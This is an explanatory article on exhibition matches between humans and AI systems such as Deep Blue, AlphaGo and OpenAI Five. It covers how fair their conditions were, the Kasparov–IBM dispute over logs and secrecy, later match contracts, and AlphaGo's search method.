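# Exhibition matches between humans and AI: their conditions, the disputes over them, and what they show about AI progress

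## What an exhibition match tests and what makes one fair

An exhibition match between humans and AI is a public contest, outside normal title competition, that a company, laboratory or broadcaster arranges to show what an AI system can do against chosen human opponents. The best known took place in New York in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, over six games. Later matches moved to the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, which professionals play for large prizes. AI companies issue these challenges partly to demonstrate their technology, as the Korean business paper Financial News observes. Because the organiser often has a stake in the outcome, people tend to argue about the terms as much as the play.

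In a title match, a governing body sets the rules and the winner becomes champion. Deep Blue won no title by beating Kasparov, who remained world champion. A tournament ranks many entrants under common rules, and in AI research the entrants are usually all machines. At RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, robots play soccer against each other. *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) describes the first game there between two full teams of humanoids.

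Writers on AI often blur the line between an exhibition match and a benchmark. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, define a benchmark as a set of test cases that pose different challenges to a system. They want other researchers to be able to repeat it and compare their own systems on it. They call a match against a human champion a milestone challenge, meaning one problem in one environment under specified constraints. They find these matches impressive but think the matches yield "very limited interpretable results". The winning system usually combines many components and costs a great deal to run, and often no second system exists to compare it with.

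Match conditions are anything settled before or during play that can affect the result, such as the rules, the equipment, access to information and the number of games. Two recurring conditions are the time control, which sets how long each side may think, including overtime, and the interface, which is how a player receives information about the game and carries out actions. The table lists the main matches since 1996, with the machine's score first.

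| Year | System | Opponent | Format | Score | Condition most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | Garry Kasparov | Chess, six games each time | 2–4, then 3½–2½ | Kasparov's lack of access to the machine's earlier games and records |
| 2011 | Watson (IBM) | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter | *Jeopardy!*, two games with combined winnings | $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 | The buzzer |
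| 2016, 2017 | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) | Lee Sedol, then Ke Jie | Go, five games, then three | 4–1, then 3–0 | Computing power, and pressure that only the human feels |
| 2018–2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | The professionals TLO and MaNa | StarCraft II, ten games in private and one live | 10–0, then 0–1 | View of the map and speed of action |
| 2018, 2019 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Professional teams, then the world champions OG | Dota 2, two games each time | 0–2, then 2–0 | A reduced version of the game |
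| 2026 | KataGo (open-source) | Shin Jinseo | Go, three games | 1–2 | Two extra stones for Shin |

In some exhibitions, the score hardly matters. In August 2026, a humanoid robot made by Galbot played singles against the former tennis champion Zheng Jie. According to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026), Zheng raised the difficulty during the rallies until the robot fell on its back, and it then got up. An opponent who adjusts her play to show what the machine can do is helping with a demonstration, whereas Shin was playing for 250 million won and a car.

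### From a score to a conclusion

A spectator who has watched a machine win may draw any of these conclusions, and the evidence gets thinner with each line:

1. The machine won these games.
2. It is stronger than its opponent under these conditions.
3. It is stronger at the game.
4. It has the ability that people thought the game required.
5. AI in general has advanced.

A winning score shows only that the machine won that match. Showing that it is stronger under the same conditions takes enough games to rule out luck or a bad day, and exhibition matches are short. Deep Blue won by a single point in 1997. TD-Gammon, an earlier IBM program that played backgammon, was tested over more games. Between 1991 and 1992, its successive versions played more than a hundred games against leading players, and the last version lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.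 Because dice add luck to backgammon, that close result is weaker evidence of equal strength than it seems.

A win under particular conditions shows who is better at the game only if people would ordinarily play under those conditions. Headlines generalize from the match to the game without comment, for human winners as well as for AI. The headline of 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Shin's victory, begins with the two stones he received, while the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits them. Someone who read only the English headline could easily conclude that the best human is again stronger than the best programs at Go, which a win with two extra stones does not establish.

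The claim about ability assumes that nobody could play the game well without that ability. Chess had long served as a stand-in for intelligence. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions and evaluating them with rules that experts had written, and many people then decided that chess had never needed intelligence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) treats this as an example of AI's "ever-moving goalpost", in which people stop believing that a problem takes intelligence once a machine solves it. That is a fair complaint about some critics, but people can also be wrong in good faith about what a task demands. In vision research, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for a visual reasoning task, contrary to earlier suggestions. A machine's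 win may therefore be evidence about the machine or about the game, and a spectator can't tell which from the score.

A match win shows progress in AI generally only if the method also works elsewhere, and what a system does in a match is a poor guide to what else it can do. Gerald Tesauro, who built TD-Gammon, named robot control and financial trading as possible uses of its method, but warned that scarce data and the lack of a model for predicting the results of actions might limit it there. Few commentators on later matches were as careful. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) reviewed what researchers and journalists wrote about AI wins from backgammon to Dota 2, and found that they tended to speculate from a result in one game about machines that beat humans at nearly everything. The paper notes that its examples are not a statistical sample.

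### Seven ways in which a match can be unequal

Canaan and colleagues roughly define a contest as unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. They then sort the usual complaints about human–AI matches into seven dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Input fairness concerns what each side perceives. OpenAI's Dota 2 system received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight as a list of numbers, while a human has to click on each unit. Output fairness concerns what each side can do, and how quickly and precisely. The same system could choose an ability and its target in a single command, while a human needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement.

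Experience fairness means that both sides have practised equally. AlphaGo learned largely through self-play, improving by playing against copies of itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers about future milestones, estimates that it played a hundred million such games, 2,000 times the perhaps 50,000 games Lee Sedol has played in his whole life. Knowledge fairness concerns access to information that others have compiled. Deep Blue could look up openings and endgames in a database during play, which most competitions forbid humans to do.

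Compute fairness would require equal computing power, but nobody has a good unit for it. Watts are hard to compare because a brain also runs a body, and it is hard to say how much of its energy goes into the chess. Counting the positions each side examines favours the computer heavily. In one of the paper's comparisons, a program that searches ahead is a little like a player trying out moves on spare boards, which competitive play does not allow.

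Psychological fairness concerns fear, fatigue and nerves, which affect people but not programs. After losing to AlphaGo, Ke Jie said psychological factors may be "the weakest part of human beings". Common-sense fairness concerns everyday knowledge, which usually gives the human an advantage. A person playing an unfamiliar video game can guess that they should collect a coin, attack a spider and avoid a fire, while a program that learns only from the game's pixels starts without that knowledge.

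How much each dimension matters depends on the game. A human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and hardly anyone thought a robot arm would have made the match fairer. In video games, most fairness problems come from how the AI receives information and carries out its actions.

Organisers of human sport treat the seven dimensions very differently. They regulate the body, with weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but mostly count experience, knowledge, calculation and steady nerves as skill. Canaan and colleagues note the oddity that people praise a human for calculating further ahead but may call a machine unfair for doing the same. So part of the complaint against machines must be about the kind of contest people believed they were watching, rather than inequality as such.

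### The essence of the game

Roboticists have had to face that question because RoboCup's long-term aim is for robots to beat the best human soccer team by 2050. In *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) asked what the robots would have to be like for such a match to count as soccer. They proposed as a test that the rules must preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at soccer and not at something resembling it.

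Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), in *The human in the loop*, show that the official rules are not enough, because they place no limit on a player's size, shape or means of moving the ball. A team could block its goal with a robot of the same size, or fire the ball into the corner from a cannon, but neither would impress people much. The restrictions that Stone and colleagues proposed therefore go beyond the official rules. Robots may not be much faster, stronger or more precise than people, teammates must differ somewhat in their abilities, and they may communicate only through sounds that humans can hear.

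This test helps judge whether a system that is "stronger under these conditions" is also "stronger at the game". Passing it requires much less than equality in all seven dimensions. A robot striker could have practised in simulation for a thousand years and still pass, as long as it runs at a human pace. The test's weakness is that it relies on players agreeing about what is essential to their game, and they may not. For example, some online games sell advantages for real money, which some people accept and others consider cheating.

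A match can preserve the essence of a game and still favour one side through the arrangements around it. Rossi and colleagues think chess and Go were easier cases, because the computer could use any means to choose its next move, and if it won, it was better at the game. That seems right for the rules of play, but it leaves out much of what Kasparov objected to in 1997. He did not dispute that Deep Blue was playing chess, but he wanted to see its previous games.

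### Whether a fully fair match is possible

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a match between a human and a machine cannot be fair unless the machine is practically a human being. Organisers could try to remove the inequalities by giving the human opening tables, spare boards, a large collection of the machine's games, and even its source code. Some philosophers hold that a tool a person thinks with is as much a part of their mind as their memory is, and on that view there is no clear point where the help has to stop. In the extreme case, the human has the whole program as an aid, and the same algorithm chooses the moves for both sides.

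Organisers could instead handicap the machine by banning methods that seem unfair, starting with lookup tables and then perhaps searching ahead. But a critic can describe any method a computer uses as merely following instructions, so this reasoning would eventually rule out every method and imply that no machine has ever truly played anything. Some inequalities, such as the human player's nerves, would remain under either approach. Adding random errors to a program's judgement at tense moments could imitate nerves, but it would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. Only a system with something like a human body and a history of human experiences would be equal to a human opponent in every respect.

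Two humans are never equal in every dimension either, so this argument about complete equality, though hard to fault, proves less than it seems to. Human players differ in training, memory and nerve, and the better player wins partly because of those differences. The paper's starting definition counts only circumstances that *should not* affect the game, which is far less demanding than complete equality. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, "anthropofabulation", in which critics judge machines against an inflated picture of what humans can do. Expecting a human–AI match to be fairer than any match between humans has ever been looks like a similar mistake.

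The more promising reply is that a comparison has to be fair only for the question it is meant to answer. Turing (1950) took this view when he proposed testing machine thinking through written conversation. He didn't want to penalise a machine for its looks or a man for losing a race to an aeroplane, so he chose a format that made both irrelevant. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this idea to studies of image recognition. Researchers can put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the human, or give each a version of the task that suits it, depending on which difference they want to rule out. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish "human-level" performance, which means matching human scores, from "human-like" performance, which includes making similar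 mistakes. A match can show at most human-level performance, and for that purpose the machine doesn't need to feel nervous as a human player might.

The conditions that make a match fair depend on the question it is meant to answer. If the question is whether any computer can outplay the best human at Go, the computer's hardware and hundred million practice games are fair advantages. A test of whether a program makes better decisions in StarCraft II requires both sides to act at roughly the same speed, or the faster player may win for that reason alone. If the question is whether a machine learns as efficiently as a person, the amount of practice matters most. Some of the milestones in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* include such conditions. One requires a system to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time using only video of the screen, and another requires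 a system to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes of play.

Canaan and colleagues come close to accepting this. They write that matches with many inequalities still have value, that later research often removes the advantages people complained about, and that some real-world tasks may need inhuman speed. They mainly object to using a match to decide whether AI has reached human-level intelligence in general. The reply does not help much with that use, because nobody can say which conditions would make one game a fair test of general intelligence. It works well for claims about strength at a particular game, though it requires organisers to state the question before play starts and choose conditions that fit it.

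In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the League of Legends world champions, T1, in 2026. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* called it an exhibition match; it had apparently not taken place by early December 2026. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes two conditions. Grok may see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and it may not react or click faster than a human. These conditions address input and output, the usual sources of complaint in video games. But Musk also claimed that Grok 5 could play any game after reading the instructions, and neither condition limits how much League of Legends it may practise beforehand. If it trained on millions of games and then beat T1, it would have a good claim to be stronger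 at League of Legends, but the match would not have tested whether it can learn a game from the instructions.

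## Who sets the terms and who sees the records: Deep Blue and Kasparov

IBM and Garry Kasparov never agreed on the purpose of their two matches. Kasparov saw them as a scientific experiment on how humans and machines make decisions. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, told Spicer (2005) in *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* that the team wanted to finish the job and beat the world champion, whoever he was. The difference mattered little in 1996, because Kasparov won. After he lost in 1997, most of his complaints were about things that a competitor would keep private but a scientist running an experiment would share.

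### The terms of the two matches

The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996, over six games at tournament speed. *Rules*, a page IBM published for spectators, lists a prize fund of $500,000, with 80% for the winner. Kasparov lost the first game. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, which the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat wrote soon after the rematch, he then studied the program's play, found weaknesses, and won three of the remaining five games. He drew the other two and won the match 4–2.

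For the rematch in New York in May 1997, the prize fund rose to $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. Kasparov was therefore guaranteed at least as much as he had received for winning in 1996. IBM paid the prize fund, which it could afford because the publicity from the first match had been worth far more to it than the prize. Deep Blue won 3½–2½, and IBM kept the winner's share for its own research funds, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*.

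IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the company paying him. Schaeffer and Plaat concede that he had a point about this, since IBM was also paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They don't question the officials' integrity, and they add that the arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

The two matches were organised somewhat differently. In an interview 27 years after the rematch, Kasparov told the chess journalist Peter Doggers that IBM had not organised the first match (Doggers, *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had organised it. In 1997 IBM ran the event and prepared the venue, but the ACM still appointed the arbiter, whom both sides had to accept, and an appeals board that could inspect the playing hall and each side's rooms. These provisions are in the 1997 rules, which Yergin (2005) posted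 on a computer-chess forum in *A Blast from the past*.

A second difference is that the 1996 rules required IBM's operator to give the arbiter a computer printout within an hour of each game, while the 1997 list has no such requirement. The 1996 page only summarizes the contract, and the 1997 list may also be a summary, so the full 1997 contract could have kept the clause. But if it did, the later quarrel over printouts would be hard to explain.

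### How Kasparov came to play without seeing any games

Kasparov says he never hesitated about a rematch. After the 1996 match he visited IBM's laboratory, gave a talk about the games and discussed them with the team. Hsu told Spicer that Kasparov also used the machine there to test a bishop sacrifice he had considered during the match, and was relieved to find that it would have been a mistake. Kasparov also hoped for a wider partnership, in which IBM would replace Intel as the sponsor of a series of rapid chess tournaments. By his account, IBM agreed but later dropped the idea.

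The one condition Kasparov says he insisted on was seeing Deep Blue's games beforehand, so that he would not have to guess how it played, as he had in Philadelphia. IBM agreed, but the fine print covered only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had not played in any. "Professionally, that was very stupid of me," he told Doggers. This is his own recollection, and he has a grievance, but the story also reflects badly on him, which makes it easier to believe.

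Hsu had a practical explanation. According to an attendee's report of his 1998 talk, which Tueschen (1998) quoted in an online discussion, he said the team first assembled the full machine just two weeks before the match. Its software still had bugs, and the team was unlikely to hand over games from those two weeks with the match so close. That explains the lack of games from the finished machine. But a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country playing exhibition games, which presumably did not count as official competitions either.

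IBM, by contrast, had plenty of material on Kasparov, since anyone could buy a CD with hundreds of thousands of grandmasters' games. The company hired the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on the machine full time from August 1996. He played it daily and took back his own moves until he could identify where it had gone wrong. Other grandmasters, including Miguel Illescas of Spain, helped to test it. Gerald Tesauro, who had built TD-Gammon, helped to tune the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, lists "methods to disguise the computer's strategy" among the improvements for the rematch.

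On the day of the last game, the New York Times reported that IBM had brought in more grandmasters for the final week and had denied doing so. In *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, Fine quotes Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, where the project began. Sleator called such secrecy "highly unusual" for a project that IBM classed as research.

Sleator was right about research, but most chess players also hide their analysis from rivals before a match. They can't hide their past games, though. IBM's secrecy about its methods was normal for a competitor, but an opponent with no public record of past games was unusual, even in chess.

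### A machine that could change during the match

Under the rules of both matches, IBM could replace any hardware or software "at any time during play", as long as it was not Kasparov's turn to move. In 1997, Kasparov received five extra minutes if the technicians had to work in the playing hall. He told Doggers that the machine crashed more than once. He thought a crash should end the game, "like a heart attack", because nobody on his side could check what had restarted. Ken Thompson, an expert on computer chess, was there as a neutral observer, but Kasparov doubted that even he could have known what had restarted.

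IBM's team could alter whatever it liked between games. Human players also change their approach during a match, with help from their coaches, and Kasparov had his own advisers in New York, including the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian and the computer specialist Frederic Friedel. If IBM had been unable to change anything, he could have found a weakness and exploited it repeatedly, as he had begun to do in Philadelphia. The problem was that neither he nor the arbiter could see what had changed. Unlike a person, a program adjusted overnight might not be recognisably the same player the next day.

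The rules also let IBM's operator offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting the machine. In the fifth game of the 1996 match, the team turned down Kasparov's offer of a draw, and Deep Blue went on to lose. Some human involvement was therefore legal, but in 1997 Kasparov suspected that it had gone further than the rules allowed.

### Game 2, move by move

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. In the second, on 4 May, he played Black and chose a cramped, closed position because programs usually handled those badly.

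Deep Blue played well in game 2, and Hsu gave Spicer part of the reason. Beginners learn to put their rooks on a file, one of the board's eight columns, that has no pawns in the way. Benjamin had shown the team that it can be better to line the pieces up behind a file that is still blocked and open it at the best moment. The team built a bonus for such positions into the hardware. In game 2 Deep Blue massed its pieces on one closed file, and Kasparov had to keep defending against a breakthrough that the machine could delay indefinitely. Some of the play that felt human to him therefore came from what Benjamin had taught the team before the game.

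Late in the game, Deep Blue could have won pawns by moving its queen to b6. Instead, on move 37, it played a quiet bishop move, Be4, which denied Black the counterplay that the queen move would have allowed. Kasparov claimed that only the best players in the world could find Be4.

Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation relies on how such programs search. The program looks at every line of play to a certain depth, picks the most promising move, and then repeats the search one step deeper. If the score of that move drops sharply at the new depth, the program spends extra time looking for a better one. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move. Here the queen move ranked highest at first, but the deeper search showed that Kasparov would get a lot in return for his pawns, and the top choice changed several times. Deep Blue settled on Be4 after roughly 15 minutes, and all the relevant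 consequences lay within the depth it could search.

Kasparov never fully accepted this. He recalled being told that winning the pawns was "too dangerous", and objected that danger is a human judgement, while a program has only numbers. He argued that if three pawns count as 300 points and the machine scored Be4 at 51, it must have valued Black's counterplay at around 250, and he wanted to see where it had done so. He told Doggers that the team showed him a drop in the score but never that calculation.

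Eight moves later he resigned. Chess players on the internet soon found that he need not have. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, he could have moved his queen to e3 and, after White captured a bishop, brought his rook to e8. Black then checks the white king again and again, and the game is a draw by repetition. A careless king move by Deep Blue one turn earlier had made this possible. His team waited until lunch the next day, and a glass of wine, before telling him. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he thought for five minutes and then admitted he had missed it. (Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* is more careful and calls the position "possibly drawn".)

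Kasparov later said that he would have tried the queen move against a person, but he assumed that the machine must have seen everything. Knowing so little about his opponent put him at a disadvantage here, because he credited it with more foresight than it had.

After game 3, Kasparov publicly asked how a machine could be subtle enough to find Be4 and then overlook a simple draw. He suggested that human players might have been choosing some of its moves. The suggestion infuriated Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's programmers.

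Programmers found nothing strange in the combination, because the program could search far enough to see the consequences of Be4, while the repeated checks went a few moves beyond its range. Hsu's book apparently blames the oversight on a bug instead. Kasparov remarked to Doggers that IBM's bugs always seemed to help IBM, and Doggers pointed out that IBM had nearly lost the game because of this one. Either explanation is more plausible than secret help from a grandmaster. Commercial programs later chose Be4 on their own, which removes the main reason for thinking that a machine could not have found it. However, two programs that an enthusiast tried in 2006 would not make the pawn capture that Deep Blue had played one move earlier.

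### Who should see the logs

A log is the machine's record of its calculations before each move. It would show the lines Deep Blue considered, the score it gave each, and when its preferred move changed. If a person had overruled the program, the move played would not match the one the search preferred. The log was therefore the obvious way to settle the matter, and Kasparov asked for an independent official to examine it.

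IBM's programmers agreed to seal the daily printouts but, as Fine reported, did not promise to give them to Kasparov later. Two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote in Time magazine that he still had not received the complete set. IBM later put the logs on its website. The Chessprogramming wiki's list of forum posts shows that members of a computer-chess forum were discussing the game 2 log by June 2003.

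During the match, IBM had a good reason to keep the logs from Kasparov. With four games still to play, they would have shown him how Deep Blue judged positions, which no human opponent would reveal. But that reason didn't apply to an arbiter, or to anyone once the match was over. By the time IBM published the logs, it could persuade only people who already trusted it, because it was the accused party and had held the evidence all along. A neutral official given a copy on the night of 4 May could have ended the argument before game 3.

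*My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, a post on the TalkChess forum, goes further and proposes showing spectators readable logs during the game. Its writer does not believe IBM's team would have cheated, and blames Kasparov for accusing them without evidence and IBM for not providing sample games.

Kasparov eventually came close to that position himself. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he writes that for years he had answered "I don't know" when asked whether Deep Blue cheated, and that his answer was now "no". *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017) quotes the passage and notes that Kasparov apologises in several places for his behaviour. *Dennis Hassabis reviews Deep Thinking* (Hassabis, 2017) summarises Kasparov's conclusion as that IBM probably did not cheat but broke the spirit of fair competition by obscuring useful information. In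 a talk later that year, summarised in ChessBase's *Kasparov on deep learning in chess*, he said that IBM had bent the rules in its own favour and that his own preparation had been "quite lousy". By the time of the interview with Doggers, some of his old doubt had returned, and he was again talking about "very mysterious moments" in game 2.

The evidence supports the 2017 version. Nothing that has come out since 1997 shows that a human chose Deep Blue's moves, but IBM's control of the information is well documented, in part by IBM itself.

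### Two later stories: a bug in game 1 and a prepared trap in game 6

Hassabis reports that Kasparov, in *Deep Thinking*, dispels a popular story that a bug in Deep Blue led to his defeat. On its 44th move in game 1, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move, supposedly because a bug made it fall back on a default when it couldn't decide. The statistician Nate Silver proposed that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and was so shaken that he lost the next day, and the *Man vs Machine* page repeats this. Kasparov is the best witness to his own state of mind. He also had little reason to be frightened at that point, since he won the game one move later.

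Deep Blue did have a fault in game 1, though a less dramatic one. Just before the match, the team had sharply increased the weight the program gave to king safety. Hsu told Spicer that they overdid it, and that beyond a certain point the program could not distinguish a very bad position from an extremely bad one.

The dispute about game 6 is harder to resolve. With the score level, Kasparov played the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he rarely used, and on his seventh move pushed a pawn to h6. Deep Blue sacrificed a knight for a pawn, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. In 2018 remarks quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Kasparov said he had known about the sacrifice but expected the knight to retreat, because he did not think a machine would give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight.

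In 2009 Illescas told the magazine *New In Chess* that the team had worked on that variation on the morning of the game. Kasparov wrote to the editors that this came close to vindicating him. *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009) reports that he had never played the line before and did not believe anyone would have prepared for it by chance. He has also told Doggers that, according to Illescas's book, IBM replaced the guard outside his rest room with one who understood Russian. If true, that would be much more serious than any opening preparation, but it is Kasparov's account of what Illescas wrote, and Illescas has since retreated from the other part of his story.

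Hsu and Benjamin both say that the knight sacrifice was in the machine's opening book weeks before the match. Hsu told Spicer that the team had looked at the exact position about two months earlier, after an article described someone beating a computer from that position as Black. When Doggers wrote to Illescas about the discrepancy, Illescas deferred to Benjamin, who "knew better about the Caro–Kann". Kasparov had begun game 4 with the same first move, so the team could have had reason to check Caro-Kann lines before game 6 without help from a spy. The rules allowed the preparation on either date.

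Doggers's interview contains a better clue to what went wrong. Malcolm Pein, a British chess master, told Doggers that Kasparov's team had become convinced that Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a commercial program. Pein told them they were wrong but bought them a copy anyway. Kasparov confirmed that he had looked at this position with such a program before the game, and that the program moved the knight back. IBM had shown his team none of Deep Blue's games, so they had studied the wrong program. Seeing even a few might have prevented that mistake, but Kasparov himself chose to play an unfamiliar opening at such a bad time.

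Kasparov also regretted the schedule. Games 5 and 6 fell on consecutive days, and he told Doggers that he needed a day between them to recover. Those games were also on consecutive days in the 1996 match, and he won both.

### The third match that never happened

In the Time article, Kasparov challenged IBM to a third match, on terms that each addressed something that had gone wrong in New York. The match would last ten games over 20 days, so that he could rest after each one. He would receive in advance the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played, with his representative present, against a neutral player or another computer. IBM would step down as organiser. To show that he was not after the money, Kasparov proposed that the winner take the whole prize.

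Most of this was reasonable, and an independent organiser should have been easy to accept. The request for logs went beyond what a human challenger would have to provide, because chess players can see an opponent's games without having access to the thinking behind the moves. Kasparov had asked for less at the press conference after game 6, where he called on IBM to "play competitive chess". Fine explains that this meant making past games available and leaving the machine alone during a match.

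IBM declined a rematch and retired Deep Blue. Kasparov thinks the reason was commercial, since the company already had its victory and even a drawn match would have been a disaster. Hsu similarly said that the press would have found another match less interesting, but he later tried to arrange one himself. In October 1999 he had just left IBM and was looking for private money to build a chess card for an ordinary PC that could play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002, according to *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999), which reports on a talk he gave. Three months later he announced that the match was unlikely. He said that Kasparov had effectively backed down, according to the newspaper column *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000). Each man blames the other side, and both may be partly right, since IBM refused in 1997 and Hsu's later offer came without IBM's machine.

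Deep Blue's retirement limits what anyone can conclude from the result. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess in New York but failed to convert his chances. They also wrote that IBM "bought the right to play Kasparov; they did not earn it". A human challenger has to qualify through the Candidates' Matches against other leading grandmasters. Deep Blue skipped that stage, so it never had to show that it could beat players with different styles, such as Anatoly Karpov. That objection is stronger as a point about evidence than as a complaint about IBM's conduct, since exhibition matches normally involve paying the opponent. IBM chose the one opponent, kept the machine's other games private, and then withdrew it, so nobody could check the six public games against anything else.

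### What Kramnik's contracts changed

Later organisers adopted several of Kasparov's demands, including for his own 2003 match in New York against the Israeli program Deep Junior. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) prints the rules, which David Levy, a veteran of computer chess, spent months negotiating and settled only days before the start. FIDE, the world chess federation, appointed the arbiter. Kasparov received a copy of the program that was no more than six months old. After each game the operator had to give the arbiter the log and a copy of the program, so that officials could recreate a suspicious position. A technical committee also received the logs, but Kasparov did not. Officials could therefore check that the machine had chosen its own moves without showing its opponent how it analysed positions, two issues that the 1997 dispute had conflated. The rules also explicitly barred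 chess experts from influencing the moves, which the 1997 list had taken for granted.

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, obtained better terms. He played the German program Deep Fritz over eight games in Bahrain in 2002 and six in Bonn in 2006, and had the program in advance both times. ChessPro's *Match Rules* gives the 2006 terms in full. Kramnik was to receive the final version by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game. After that the programmers could only fix bugs, and they had to tell him about each change and show him its effect. They could add a few moves to the opening book between games, but the arbiter had to type them in. While the program was playing from its book, Kramnik could see on a screen every move in the book and the weight the program gave it. After each game his team received a printout of the program's analysis. He could also have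 the program copied from the tournament computer during the match, to check that it was the one he had practised against.

The agreement left little to suspect compared with 1997, but there was still some room for argument. It counted "obvious positional errors" as bugs while forbidding any new positional knowledge, and the line between the two isn't clear. A copy also wouldn't always repeat the machine's moves because, according to the rules, the memory setting makes its choices slightly random.

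| | Deep Blue, 1996 | Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Junior, 2003 | Deep Fritz, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the arbiter | Named in the rules (Mike Valvo) | The ACM, with both sides' consent | FIDE, with both sides' consent | The organiser, UEP |
| What the champion received beforehand | No games, by Kasparov's account | Games from official competitions, of which there were none | A recent copy of the program | The final version |
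| Changes between games | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Bug fixes and small additions to the opening book |
| Records after each game | Printout to the arbiter | No requirement in the published rules | Log and program to officials only | Printout to the arbiter and the champion's team |

The Bonn match also had a different sponsor, the energy company RAG. According to ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, Kramnik received $500,000 for playing and would have received $1 million if he had won. The makers of Deep Fritz neither paid Kramnik nor chose the officials.

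Even with better terms, Kramnik did not win either of his matches against Deep Fritz. In Bahrain in 2002 he led 2½–½ after three games, but the match ended 4–4. Practice with the program may have helped him take the early lead, though he was one of the best players in the world and might have led anyway. Deep Fritz ran on eight ordinary processors in that match and examined about three million positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) gives the result in Bonn as 4–2 to the machine.

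The contracts changed how much a win by the machine could prove. Kramnik could practise for eight weeks against a fixed copy of Deep Fritz, an advantage no human rival would have given him. When Deep Fritz won anyway, he could not say that the program was unfamiliar or that someone might have altered it overnight. IBM could not have offered Kasparov quite the same thing, because Deep Blue ran on custom chips and could not be installed on a laptop. But practice games or a few recent logs would have served a similar purpose and made IBM's victory more convincing.

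The 2006 score understates how well Kramnik played. In the second game, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, he overlooked a checkmate in one move, which astonished even the program's operator. Better terms, such as access to the machine's opening book and analysis, could not have prevented such a basic mistake.

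## Clocks, computing power and handicaps in Go matches

Deep Blue might never have found its famous bishop move in game 2 against Kasparov if it had had a stricter clock or slower chips. The moves of any program that searches ahead depend on its thinking time and hardware. The Go matches played between 2015 and 2026 give some idea of how much these matter, and in the latest of them the human also had a head start.

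Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Black moves first, so in an even game White receives compensation points, called komi. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move.

### How thinking time becomes playing strength

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo reduced the search with two neural networks. The policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. The value network estimates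 who will win from a given position.

During a game, AlphaGo runs simulations from the current position. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers, the average result of that move so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A likely move therefore gets attention early, and the bonus fades as the visits add up. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program scores it by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. That score updates the average of every move along the line. When the time is up, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

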